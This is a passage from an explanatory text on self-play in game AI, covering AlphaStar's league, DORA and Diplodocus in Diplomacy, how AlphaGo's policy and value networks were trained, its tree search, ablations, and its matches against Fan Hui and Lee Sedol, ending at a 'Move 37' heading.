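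In fictitious play, only the average of the strategies played so far converges. The current strategy keeps switching between rock, paper and scissors, and anyone who knows which move it is currently repeating can beat it every time. A program that relies on fictitious play must therefore keep its past versions and choose among them at random, or learn to imitate their average.

### Pools of past opponents and AlphaStar's league

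AlphaGo's designers applied the same idea to a neural network by training it against a pool of its saved earlier versions. If the network can no longer beat an old version, it starts losing some of its training games, and training can then correct the weakness. The drawback is that many games are against opponents the network already beats almost every time.

DeepMind developed this method furthest in AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II. Players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, and they see only the parts of the map near their own units. A game has thousands of steps, with about 10^26 possible actions at each one. Different types of unit counter one another much as in rock-paper-scissors. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained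 AlphaStar.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training also penalized it for departing from the imitation policy and sometimes added rewards for following strategies from human games.

The opponents came from a league of 12 learning agents and frozen copies of their earlier versions. Three of the learning agents were main agents, one for each playable race in StarCraft II, and were meant to beat everyone. Each main agent played 35% of its games against the latest main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league. The other 15% were against main agents it could no longer beat and past exploiters, or more self-play if there were none.

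The league chose among past players with a rule that favours difficult opponents. If the agent beats a player with probability *x*, that player's weight is (1 − *x*) raised to some power. If the power is 2 and the agent beats three past players 95%, 80% and 40% of the time, their weights are 0.0025, 0.04 and 0.36, so the agent would play about 89% of these games against the third player and fewer than 1% against the first.

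The other nine agents were exploiters. Three main exploiters trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses. Six league exploiters trained against all past players, to find strategies that no player in the league could beat. An exploiter could be useful even if it was easy to beat. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's flaws.

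Training took 44 days and produced almost 900 players. AlphaStar then played anonymously on the game's official server, with limits on its speed and its view of the map. It won 61 of its last 90 games and reached the top league, Grandmaster, with all three races, which placed it above 99.8% of ranked players. The version trained only to imitate humans ranked above 84%. These games did not test how AlphaStar would do against people who played it repeatedly to look for weaknesses. One professional who had played it could still spot some.

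Vinyals and colleagues also compared ways of choosing opponents in a smaller set-up, with one map, one race and shorter training. The last column below gives the agent's lowest win rate against any earlier version, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against an earlier version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
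| Past versions, favouring difficult ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest, half difficult past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Naive self-play learned quickly but forgot some of what it had learned. Playing all past versions equally reduced the forgetting but left the agent far weaker after the same amount of training. The mixture kept both advantages, although its 21-point lead over naive self-play means it would win only about 53% of games between them. Exploiters improved strength more. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

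Human data mattered more than either. Without it, the rating was 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. Starting from the imitation policy raised the rating to 1,020, adding a penalty for departing from that policy raised it to 1,400, and adding human strategies raised it to 1,540. An agent that starts by playing StarCraft at random is very unlikely to find a long sequence of actions that builds a new kind of army and uses it well. So although the league solved the problem of cycles, AlphaStar relied on human data for much of its exploration.

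### Hidden information, more players and shared interests

Hidden information makes self-play harder but doesn't change its goal, which is to find an equilibrium strategy. The minimax theorem still holds, and programs based on self-play have beaten top professionals at two-player poker. But the equilibrium may require random choices, so the training method has to find the right probabilities as well as good moves.

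*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that did well against top human players but usually lost to a program trained specifically to beat it. In the board game Diplomacy, players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously, and in the "no-press" form they cannot talk. The researchers trained their program, DORA, on a two-player version using only self-play. It scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. They then trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of DORA, and it won 90.5% of the time. It still won 85.8% of the time when DORA was allowed to search for additional moves during play.

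The guarantee doesn't hold with more than two players. The full game of Diplomacy has seven players and is still zero-sum overall, but two of them can both gain by attacking a third. To do so they must coordinate, because one player's order to support an attack works only if it exactly matches the attack the other player orders. Two plans might work equally well, just as it doesn't matter whether a country drives on the left or the right as long as everyone does the same. A program trained by self-play can settle on one convention and never learn to deal with players who use another.

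This seems to have happened to DORA. A player as strong as its six opponents would score about 14.3%, or one seventh. A single DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, a program trained on human games, while a single SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs. SearchBot should have done better if DORA were simply weak. Two versions of DORA from separate training runs were also incompatible, scoring 7.5% and 3.2% when each played alone against six copies of the other.

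A tournament with human players confirmed the problem. Bakhtin and colleagues entered a DORA agent in 50 games, each with six humans, and it came 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Their remedy was to keep self-play close to human conventions. The new agents, called Diplodocus, learned to maximize

*u* − *λD*

where *u* is the expected reward, *D* measures how far the agent's policy is from one that imitates humans, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Two versions came first and third, although the margins of error were too wide to show that they were better than the best humans.

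Self-play can work with more than two players. It has produced superhuman programs for six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate. Self-play becomes harder as players need more shared conventions. Language is the extreme case, because agents that invented a way to communicate through self-play alone would almost certainly not invent English.

### Positions that self-play never reaches

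Even in a two-player zero-sum game, a program trained by self-play learns only from the positions its own games reach. Proofs that self-play methods find an equilibrium typically assume that training visits every position repeatedly. This is impossible in Go, where even a billion games would reach only a tiny fraction of the positions. The program has to rely on its network to generalize to the rest.

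Self-play tends to miss moves that the program considers bad, because the program rarely explores them. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example from two-player Diplomacy in which France has a strong position unless Austria finds one of two actions. Austria has about a one-in-a-million chance of picking one of them at random. If the network assigns these actions too low a probability, the program may never try them in training, and both its policy and its value estimate stay wrong.

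Designers can widen the range of positions by adding variation. Trying small changes to actions that already looked good raised DORA's rating from 927 to 1,023, while trying completely random actions raised it only to 956. AlphaGo Zero chose the first 30 moves of each training game partly at random and added random noise to its move probabilities throughout. Both methods mainly explore play similar to what the program already does. An opponent with a very different style can lead the program into less familiar positions, and researchers later used this to beat superhuman Go programs.

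## How AlphaGo's networks were trained

DeepMind first trained a neural network to imitate human players. It then improved a copy of that network through self-play, and trained a separate network to predict the winner of games the improved copy played against itself. Silver and colleagues describe this process for AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015. DeepMind changed parts of the process for AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol five months later.

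### Imitating human players

The examples came from 160,000 games played on KGS, an online Go server, by players ranked 6 to 9 dan. These are amateur ranks, so AlphaGo started from good amateur play rather than the games of champions. More than a third of the games were handicap games, in which the weaker player begins with extra stones. The games contained 29.4 million positions, each recorded with the move the player chose. The researchers kept one million positions for testing and trained the network on the rest. They used all eight orientations of each position, because rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change which moves are good.

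The policy network was a convolutional network, a type that had already worked well for recognizing images. Its first layer slid 5 by 5 grids of weights, called filters, across the board, and each filter produced a large number wherever the stones matched a certain pattern. Eleven more layers, with 3 by 3 filters, combined these results into larger patterns, so the result for one point could depend on stones up to 13 lines away. A final layer gave each point a score, and the softmax formula turned the scores into probabilities. The network that played Fan Hui had 192 filters per layer and about 3.9 million weights in total.

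At each step, the training program picked 16 positions at random. For each position *s*, where the human had played move *a*, it calculated a change to every weight *w*:

Δ*w* = *α* × ∂ ln *p*(*a* | *s*) / ∂*w*

It then applied the average of the 16 changes. This is the REINFORCE rule, except that the reward is always 1 and the moves are the human's instead of the network's own. Training took 340 million steps, enough to use each position about 190 times. It lasted about three weeks on 50 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once.

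The most accurate network picked the human's move in 57.0% of the test positions, while the best result from other research groups was 44.4%. Many positions have more than one good move, so not all of the remaining 43% were mistakes.

The network that scored 57.0% was too slow to use against Fan Hui because it had 256 filters per layer and averaged its predictions over all eight orientations of the board. Silver and colleagues tested several designs against the network used in that match, both without search and as part of the full program. In the table, the input grids are the 19 by 19 arrays of numbers that describe a position. Four grids show little more than the stones, 12 also show how recently each stone was played, and 48 add information about captures and other tactics.

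| Filters per layer | Input grids | Orientations averaged | Human moves predicted | Wins without search | Wins within AlphaGo | Time per position |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 192 | 4 | 1 | 47.6% | 25% | 15% | 4.8 ms |
| 192 | 12 | 1 | 54.7% | 30% | 34% | 4.8 ms |
| 192 (match network) | 48 | 1 | 55.4% | 50% | 50% | 4.8 ms |
| 256 | 48 | 1 | 55.9% | 67% | 55% | 7.1 ms |
| 256 | 48 | 8 | 57.0% | 69% | 5% | 55.3 ms |

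Small gains in accuracy could bring large gains in strength. The wider network predicted only half a percentage point more human moves than the match network, but won two thirds of the games they played against each other without search. Speed mattered just as much once the program had to look ahead. The most accurate network took more than eleven times as long per position, and AlphaGo lost 95% of its games when using it. The order of recent moves was also very informative, probably because players often respond to their opponent's last move.

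The researchers also trained a much cruder policy for rollouts, the fast simulated games that AlphaGo plays during its search. This policy adds up weights for small patterns of stones instead of passing the position through many layers. It learned from 8 million positions in human games on another server, Tygem. It predicted only 24.2% of human moves, but it took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with about 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

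### From predicting moves to winning games

In the next stage, the researchers changed the goal from matching human moves to winning. They copied the imitation network's weights into a second network of the same design and trained it with REINFORCE.

This RL policy network played games in batches of 128, each batch against a randomly chosen earlier version of itself. The researchers added its current weights to the pool of opponents every 500 batches. After 10,000 batches, it had played 1.28 million games, and the pool held about twenty versions. The training took one day on 50 GPUs.

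The researchers ran the training process twice. The first time, REINFORCE used no baseline. The second time, they by then had a network that estimated the value of positions, and using its estimates as the baseline improved the result slightly.

The RL network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network, an advantage of roughly one amateur dan rank. It also won 85% of its games against the 2-dan program Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations for every move. The RL network drew each move at random from its own probabilities, without looking ahead.

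Silver and colleagues compare that 85% with 11% for the previous best network trained only on human moves. This comparison exaggerates the effect of self-play because AlphaGo's own imitation network was probably much stronger than that earlier one. Dean (2026), who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, mistakenly attributes the 11% to AlphaGo's imitation network in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*. In a separate tournament, that network, playing without search, won 55% of its games against Pachi, which ran 400,000 simulations per move. The settings differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that better imitation accounted for more of the improvement from 11% to 85% than reinforcement learning did.

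### Learning to predict the winner

A program that looks ahead also needs to estimate the value of the positions it reaches. Nobody can compute values under perfect play for Go, so Silver and colleagues instead estimated the value when the RL network plays both sides, because it was their strongest policy.

The value network resembles the policy network, but it puts out a single number between −1 and +1. After a game with result *z*, the training program changes each weight by

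Δ*w* = *α* × [*z* − *v*(*s*)] × ∂*v*(*s*)/∂*w*

This is the direct method of learning values, without the temporal-difference shortcut.

When the researchers first trained the value network on the KGS games, it overfit, meaning that it fit its training examples closely but did much worse on new ones. Its mean squared error, the average squared difference between its predictions and the results, was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on test games.

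The cause was that they had taken many positions from each game. An average KGS game supplied about 184 positions, each one move apart and all with the same final result. The network therefore had millions of positions but only 160,000 results to learn from, and about 25 weights for each result. It could reduce its training error by memorizing how each game ended, which would not help it with new games.

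The cure was to take only one position from each game. That required tens of millions of games, far more than the human records contained, so the researchers had their networks play them. They generated each game as follows:

1. Pick a number *U* at random between 1 and 450.
2. Let the imitation network play the first *U* − 1 moves for both sides.
3. Choose move *U* completely at random from the legal moves.
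4. Let the RL network play both sides until the game ends.
5. Save the position just after the random move, together with the final result.

If *U* is 100, for example, the imitation network plays the first 99 moves, move 100 is random, and the RL network finishes the game. Only the position after move 100 becomes a training example.

The RL network plays every move after the saved position, so the result is a fair sample of the value the researchers wanted to estimate. The earlier moves only need to produce a wide variety of positions. The random move adds positions that self-play would rarely reach. Because the imitation network plays the openings, the value network learns mostly about positions that resemble human games up to the random move.

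The researchers generated 30 million positions in this way and trained the value network on them for a week, again on 50 GPUs. The error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on the test positions. These errors aren't directly comparable with those for the KGS games, because some positions are harder to judge than others. However, the gap between training and test error shrank from 0.18 to 0.008, which is evidence that the new positions reduced overfitting.

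Silver and colleagues then tested the value network on positions from human expert games. Its predictions were consistently more accurate than the average result of 100 rollouts with the fast policy. A single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as rollouts in which the RL network chose every move, and took 15,000 times less computation.

Overfitting could also be prevented without self-play. Silver and colleagues' later paper on AlphaGo Zero describes a network that learned to predict both moves and winners from the KGS games. During training, errors in predicting the winner had only a hundredth of their normal weight. The mean squared error of the winner predictions was 0.177 on the training games and 0.185 on the test games. The network also had a newer and deeper design, but using the same layers to predict moves presumably made it harder for the network to memorize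 results.

### Which networks chose the moves

AlphaGo Fan played its matches without the RL policy network, which DeepMind had trained directly on wins and losses.

| Component | Training data | Role in a match |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy network | 28.4 million positions from human games | Suggests moves to examine |
| Rollout policy | 8 million positions from human games | Plays fast simulated games |
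| RL policy network | 1.28 million self-play games | None |
| Value network | 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game | Estimates who is winning |

Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better when the imitation network proposed moves, even though the RL network was the stronger player without search. They suggest this is because humans choose a variety of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

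Suppose strong players often choose among three moves in a position. The imitation network might give them probabilities of 40%, 30% and 20%, so the search would examine all three. The RL network might give one move 95%. Without search, the RL network will usually do better, because its top move is usually good. But when that move is wrong, a search guided by the RL network's probabilities will spend little time on the alternatives. This explanation is plausible, but Silver and colleagues only presume it, and they give no win rates for the two versions of the program.

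A value network trained on games played by the RL network, the stronger player, worked better in AlphaGo than one trained on the imitation network's games. Self-play therefore influenced AlphaGo Fan's decisions mainly through the value network. Human games determined which moves the program tended to examine and how it played its rollouts. The RL network also started from weights learned from human games, and the imitation network played the openings of the games used to train the value network.

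Popular accounts often leave out this division. In *AlphaGo*, the blog post that announced the program, Silver and Hassabis (2016) say that self-play led to "much better policy networks" but not that the program took its move suggestions from the imitation network. In *From games to biology and beyond*, written for the tenth anniversary of the Lee match, Hassabis (2026) says AlphaGo learned its model of plausible moves from human games and then self-play. Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* also describes learning from expert games and then from self-play, without separating the networks. A reader of any of these could reasonably conclude that the network suggesting moves had learned to go beyond human play through self-play.

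Okun, reporting on a talk Silver gave in China in 2017, describes both the policy and value networks of AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee as trained on human games. The published papers contradict this for the value network.

Dean correctly identifies the imitation network as the one that suggested moves. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move that DeepMind's engineers said a human would choose with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, an estimate that came from this network. A program that only imitated people would almost never have played the move, so AlphaGo's other ways of judging positions must have outweighed the low probability.

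### Knowledge supplied by hand

AlphaGo did not have to work out everything from the stones. Apart from the stones, the recent moves and two constant grids, the designers supplied the policy network with 35 grids of calculated information:

- the number of empty points next to each connected group of stones, both now and after a possible move (16 grids);
- how many opposing stones a move would capture, and how many of the player's own stones it would leave open to immediate capture (16 grids);
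- whether a move would succeed in capturing stones in a ladder, or in escaping from one (2 grids). A ladder is a chase in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group as it runs across the board;
- whether a move is legal and avoids filling one of the player's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that can make a group impossible to capture (1 grid).

The value network received the same information plus a grid showing whose turn it was. Most of these quantities follow from the rules, so a program can calculate them without any judgement about good play. The ladder grids, however, contain the result of reading out a tactic that human players had identified as important. The rollout policy relied more on designed inputs. It used over 100,000 small patterns, although training on human games set the weight of each.

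The extra grids improved AlphaGo's play. A policy network that received only the stones and recent moves predicted 54.7% of human moves, close to the match network's 55.4%, but AlphaGo won only 34% of its games when it used the simpler network. Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo's networks learned purely through general-purpose methods, which was true of how the weights were adjusted but not of all the networks' inputs. However, AlphaGo had no opening book (a stored list of recommended early moves), and nobody wrote its evaluation function by hand.

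The value network's estimates also applied only to games in which White received 7.5 points of compensation, because it had learned from games with that rule. The researchers therefore kept the 7.5 points in handicap games against other programs and gave the opponent extra stones.

### What changed for the match against Lee

AlphaGo Lee's training was similar to AlphaGo Fan's, but its value network learned from stronger games. AlphaGo Fan's value network had learned from games that networks played without looking ahead. Silver and colleagues instead had the full AlphaGo Lee program play fast games against itself, using search to choose the moves. They trained a new value network on the results and repeated the procedure several times.

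This matters because a value estimate depends on who plays the rest of the game. Suppose a group of stones can survive only if its owner finds a difficult sequence of moves, and the RL network usually misses it. A value network trained on the RL network's games will rate the position as bad for that player. If the full program can find the sequence by looking ahead, that player will win more of the program's games from that position, and the next value network will rate it as good. That network then improves the search, which can produce better games for the next round. Silver and colleagues call this procedure an initial step towards AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games.

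AlphaGo Lee's policy and value networks were also larger, with 256 filters per layer instead of 192, and the researchers trained them for longer. The whole process took several months. Silver and colleagues list no change to which policy network suggested moves, and Dean's explanation of the 1-in-10,000 estimate implies that AlphaGo Lee still used one that had learned from human games.

The hardware for playing also changed, from 176 GPUs spread over many machines for AlphaGo Fan to 48 tensor processing units (TPUs) for AlphaGo Lee. TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks, and they evaluated positions faster during the search. Jouppi (2016), in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*, credits them with helping AlphaGo look further ahead in the match against Lee, but does not say they were used to train it.

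The new version, AlphaGo Lee, was much stronger than AlphaGo Fan. Silver and colleagues later rated them at 3,739 and 3,144, so AlphaGo Lee should win about 97% of games between them. According to Okun, Silver also said in the 2017 talk that AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan a three-stone handicap, but warned that handicaps may not mean the same thing between programs as between people. Neither comparison shows how much of the improvement came from the new training games, since AlphaGo Lee also had larger networks and faster chips.

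## How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo's networks could evaluate a position quickly, but a quick evaluation can miss the one reply that refutes a natural-looking move. To find such replies, AlphaGo looked ahead with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations and mostly explores the promising ones. For each move, it ran many thousands of simulations. Each simulation followed one line of play down the tree, evaluated the position at the end, and recorded the result.

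### One simulation in four steps

Silver and colleagues divide a simulation into selection, expansion, evaluation and backup.

Selection starts from the current board position. The program scores every legal move and follows the one with the highest score. It does the same for the opponent in the next position, and continues until it reaches the edge of the tree.

Expansion adds a new position to the tree. AlphaGo added a position only after simulations had reached it more than about 40 times, and it adjusted this threshold during play so that its GPUs could keep up. The imitation policy network then processed the position once, and the probabilities it assigned to the moves became their priors, or starting estimates of how promising each move was.

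Evaluation estimates who is winning at the end of the line. AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate *v* with the result *z* of one rollout:

*V* = (1 − *λ*) × *v* + *λ* × *z*

The mixing constant *λ* was 0.5, so the value network's estimate and the rollout result each counted for half. If the value network gives 0.2 and the rollout ends in a loss, scored as −1, the evaluation is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.4.

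In the backup step, the program passes this evaluation back through the line of moves. It adds one visit to each move and recalculates the move's average evaluation. If a move averaged 0.10 over 80 visits and the new evaluation is −0.4, its average falls to about 0.094. The sign of the evaluation alternates from turn to turn, because what is good for Black is bad for White.

Averaging works even though a strong opponent will choose the best reply, because selection also favors good moves for the opponent, so later simulations mostly follow the stronger replies. Suppose a move has two possible replies, one that leaves the player at −0.8 and one that leaves the player at 0.4. If simulations try both equally often, the move averages −0.2, which is too high. Once 90% of all simulations have followed the stronger reply, the average is −0.68, close to the correct −0.8.

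AlphaGo ran simulations on 40 threads at once. To stop the threads from all following the same line, it temporarily counted three extra losses for each move that a thread was exploring, and removed those losses when the simulation finished.

### The selection rule

The score that decides which move a simulation follows is

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

- *Q* is the move's average evaluation so far, between −1 and +1, for the player making the move.
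- *P* is the move's prior from the policy network.
- *n* is the number of visits to this move.
- *N* is the total number of visits to all moves from the same position.
- *c* is a constant that the designers choose.

The second part of the score is a bonus. It is large for moves the policy network rates as likely, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often.

Suppose a position has had 100 visits, all to three moves. About 300 other moves share the remaining 9% of the prior probability, so their bonuses are too small to matter yet. With *c* = 1, the bonus for move A is 0.6 × √100 / 81, or about 0.07.

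| Move | *P* | Visits | *Q* | Score with *c* = 1 | Score with *c* = 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.20 | **0.80** |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.30 | **0.35** | 0.55 |

With *c* = 1, the next simulation tries C. The policy network gives C a 1% probability of being the move a human would play, but C's single evaluation was good enough to outweigh that low prior. With *c* = 5, the setting AlphaGo used against Fan Hui, the next simulation tries B, because B has had few visits relative to its high prior.

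The constant therefore controls how long the search relies on the policy network's move probabilities before the evaluations outweigh them. In this case, a higher constant sends the search back to a conventional move and delays the unusual one, even though researchers usually say that a higher constant means more exploration.

A low prior only makes the search take longer to favour a strong move. If the three averages stayed the same, B would get the next 11 simulations and C the one after that. C would pass A in visits after about 1,250 simulations in total, compared with 180 if *c* were 1. A move with a prior of 1 in 10,000, such as the famous one in AlphaGo's second game against Lee, needs more simulations. With *c* = 5, its bonus before its first visit is 0.005 when *N* is 100 and 0.1 when *N* is 40,000. Once the search tries such a move, AlphaGo can end up choosing it if the value network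 and rollouts keep giving the resulting positions high scores.

Plaat describes a constant of 5 as high for a Go program, since earlier ones used values below 0.75. The comparison is loose, because those programs used a different formula. Still, a high constant makes sense for a fast program, because a search with more time can check more alternatives before settling on one. In experiments that used MCTS to simplify large algebraic expressions, the best constant was about 0.4 with 300 simulations and between 0.7 and 1.2 with 3,000.

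The older formula, UCT, has a bonus of *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*) and no prior, so every legal move starts out equal. In Go, the search therefore has to try about 250 moves in each position before concentrating on any of them. UCT provably finds the best move if the search runs long enough. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025) reports that researchers generally assume AlphaGo's designers found their formula by experiment, and that a theoretical justification came only later.

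Under that justification, the share of visits each move receives approximates the policy that maximizes the average evaluation minus a penalty for departing from the priors. When simulations greatly outnumber legal moves, the penalty's weight is roughly *c*/√*N*, so running a hundred times as many simulations reduces it to a tenth of its size. The priors from the human-trained network therefore influence a long search less than a short one.

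### Why the most visited move is played

When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits. Silver and Hassabis describe it more loosely as the move "most successful in simulation", which could also mean the move with the highest average value.

In the example, C has the highest average after 100 simulations, but that average comes from a single evaluation. If the next simulation through C scores −0.4, its average drops from 0.30 to −0.05. The same result would hardly change A's average. Choosing by visits protects the program from such outliers, because a move gets many visits only if its average stays high or its prior is high.

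*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) reports that the scores of the different moves approach each other as a search goes on. If they all equal some number *u*, the selection formula can be rearranged to give

1 + *n* = *c* × *P* × √*N* / (*u* − *Q*)

A move's visits are then proportional to its prior and inversely proportional to how far its average falls short of *u*. One weakness of choosing by visits is that a conventional move can stay ahead for a while after the search has found a better one, as A does in the example until about the 1,250th simulation. AlphaGo's designers allowed for this by making the program search longer whenever the most visited move did not have the highest average.

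After each turn, AlphaGo kept the part of the search tree below the moves actually played, and it continued searching while the opponent was thinking. It resigned when the average evaluation of its best move fell below −0.8, equivalent to a 10% chance of winning.

### Two ways to judge a position

The value network and the rollouts make different kinds of error. The value network's estimate can be wrong, and searching the same position again won't correct it. A rollout plays to the end and counts the score exactly, but its moves come from the crude rollout policy. A single rollout also gives little information about the position, because its result is always +1 or −1.

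Rollouts take little computation, however, so each thread could play about 1,000 per second from an empty board. The value network evaluated each position once, while every further simulation that reached the position added another rollout. AlphaGo averaged the two kinds of result separately and then combined the averages.

AlphaGo played much better with an equal mix of rollouts and the value network than with either alone. The full program won 99% of its games against a version without rollouts and 95% against a version without the value network.

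### What each part contributed

Silver and colleagues measured how much each part contributed to AlphaGo's strength by removing parts and rating the resulting programs on the Elo scale. Every version had five seconds per move. All but the last version ran on a single machine with 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and eight GPUs, although the version with only a policy network did not use the GPUs.

| Version | Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo rating |
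|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Full program | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| Search with the value network only | No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Policy network alone, no search | Yes | No | No | 1,517 |
| Search with rollouts only | No | No | Yes | 1,457 |
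| Full program on many machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3,140 |

AlphaGo needed both search and its neural networks to play at full strength. The policy network alone, which picked moves without looking ahead, was 1,373 Elo points weaker than the full program. Search without the networks was weaker still, losing 78% of its games to the policy network.

How much each part added depended on which other parts the program already had, so the table's figures of 474 points for the value network, 713 for rollouts and 813 for the policy network are not fixed contributions. Adding the policy network gained 813 points when the program already had both ways of judging positions, 959 when it had only rollouts, and 522 when it had only the value network.

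Apart from the missing part, the versions also differed in how they used their GPUs. The full program used two for the policy network and six for the value network. When the researchers removed one network, they gave all eight GPUs to the other. The ratings are also approximate. Based on them, the version without the value network should have won about 80% of its games against the version without rollouts, but it won 61%.

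The table also doesn't separate learning from search, because every version contained some learning. The versions without the policy network still took their priors from a simpler policy based on patterns of stones, and the rollout policy had learned from human games. Search without neural networks can also rate higher than 1,457, since Crazy Stone, which used more handcrafted knowledge, reached 1,929.

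The figure most relevant to reinforcement learning is the 474 points lost without the value network, because this was the only part of the match program trained on self-play games. It is an imperfect measure of what self-play contributed, because a value network trained on the imitation network's games would presumably have kept some of those points. Silver and colleagues don't say how many.

More hardware made AlphaGo much stronger, up to a point. In a separate test with two seconds per move, AlphaGo was rated 2,181 with one GPU, 2,738 with two and 2,890 with eight. The distributed version used 176 GPUs and 1,202 CPUs, more than twenty times as many of each as the single machine, and was rated 250 points higher. It won 77% of its games against the single-machine version. Going from 176 to 280 GPUs added only 28 points.

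Even with one GPU, AlphaGo was rated above Crazy Stone, so the extra GPUs can't account for all of its lead over earlier programs. These tests varied only the hardware used during play, so they don't show how much of AlphaGo's strength depended on the weeks of training on 50 GPUs.

### Other Go programs and Deep Blue

Single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi and two other programs. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. Each program used the best configuration it supported, but only AlphaGo could use GPUs, so the hardware was unequal. Most of these opponents also used MCTS, so tree search alone can't explain the gap.

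Deep Blue got its strength from a much broader search. Silver and colleagues say that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. Okun reports that, according to Silver, the later AlphaGo Lee searched 100,000 moves per second and looked about 50 moves ahead, while Deep Blue searched 100 million moves per second.

AlphaGo could search fewer positions than Deep Blue because its policy network left most moves unexplored and its value network judged the remaining positions more accurately. The value network learned from games, whereas Deep Blue's formula was written by hand. Silver and colleagues suggest that this selective approach is "perhaps closer to how humans play", though no human examines anywhere near 100,000 moves per second.

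AlphaGo's search still required a lot of computation, even though it examined fewer positions. Evaluating its networks took several orders of magnitude more computation than a traditional evaluation function, so the program used much of the computation it saved to evaluate each position better.

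## The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

AlphaGo played its first professional opponent, Fan Hui, from 5 to 9 October 2015. Fan was a 2-dan professional who had won the previous three European championships. They played one formal and one informal game each day. In the formal game each player had an hour, followed by three periods of 30 seconds. In the informal game they had only the 30-second periods. A player who doesn't move before a period ends loses that period, and a player who runs out of periods loses the game.

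Fan chose these conditions, and both sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match. AlphaGo won those 5–0, the first by 2.5 points and the rest by resignation. It won the informal games only 3–2.

AlphaGo's two losses to Fan are weak evidence that it was worse at fast games. If the losses had fallen at random among the ten games, both would have been in the five fast, informal games 22% of the time. But they do affect estimates of AlphaGo's strength. Silver and colleagues counted all ten games when they rated this version 232 Elo points above Fan, which corresponds to winning about 79% of games. The 5–0 score in the formal games alone would suggest a much larger gap.

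### Lee's standing and the terms of the match

Lee Sedol was a much stronger opponent. He held the highest professional rank, 9 dan, and had won 18 international titles. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* placed him among the top three players in the world at the time of the match. Go has several international tournaments, each with its own champion, and no single world championship. News reports still often called Lee the world champion, as did Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*.

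*AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) set out the terms of the match against Lee Sedol. Each side had two hours per game and then three periods of 60 seconds. There was no handicap, the prize was $1 million, and the players would play all five games whatever the score. According to Wikipedia, Lee also received $150,000 for taking part and $20,000 for the game he won.

AlphaGo kept searching during Lee's turns and spent about the same time on each move. Course notes from the University of Alberta suggest that this put Lee under extra time pressure, but add that professionals at his level are used to playing with little time left.

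### The five games

All five games ended in resignation, as Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* records, so none has an official margin.

| Game | Date in March 2016 | Lee's colour | Winner | Course of the game |
|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Black | AlphaGo | Complex fighting, close throughout |
| 2 | 10 | White | AlphaGo | Professionals could not tell who was ahead |
| 3 | 12 | Black | AlphaGo | AlphaGo took an early lead and kept it |
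| 4 | 13 | White | Lee | AlphaGo led until Lee's move 78 |
| 5 | 15 | Black | AlphaGo | Long endgame, 280 moves in all |

Lee tried a different approach in each of the first three games. He opened the first with an unusual seventh move, apparently to throw AlphaGo off, but the move backfired. He played the second safely. American Go E-Journal reported that AlphaGo's estimates favoured it from the middle of that game, while professional commentators still could not say who was winning. Lee said afterwards that he had never felt ahead.

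Lee was already well behind in the third game when he started a ko fight, in which the players take turns capturing at the same point and must make a threat elsewhere before each recapture. According to the Alberta notes, AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was 59% by move 28, 74% by move 54 and 84% by move 84.

After winning the fourth game as White, Lee asked to play Black in the fifth. In *Game 5*, a commentary for DeepMind, Fan explains that Lee wanted to prove he could win with either colour.

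### Move 37

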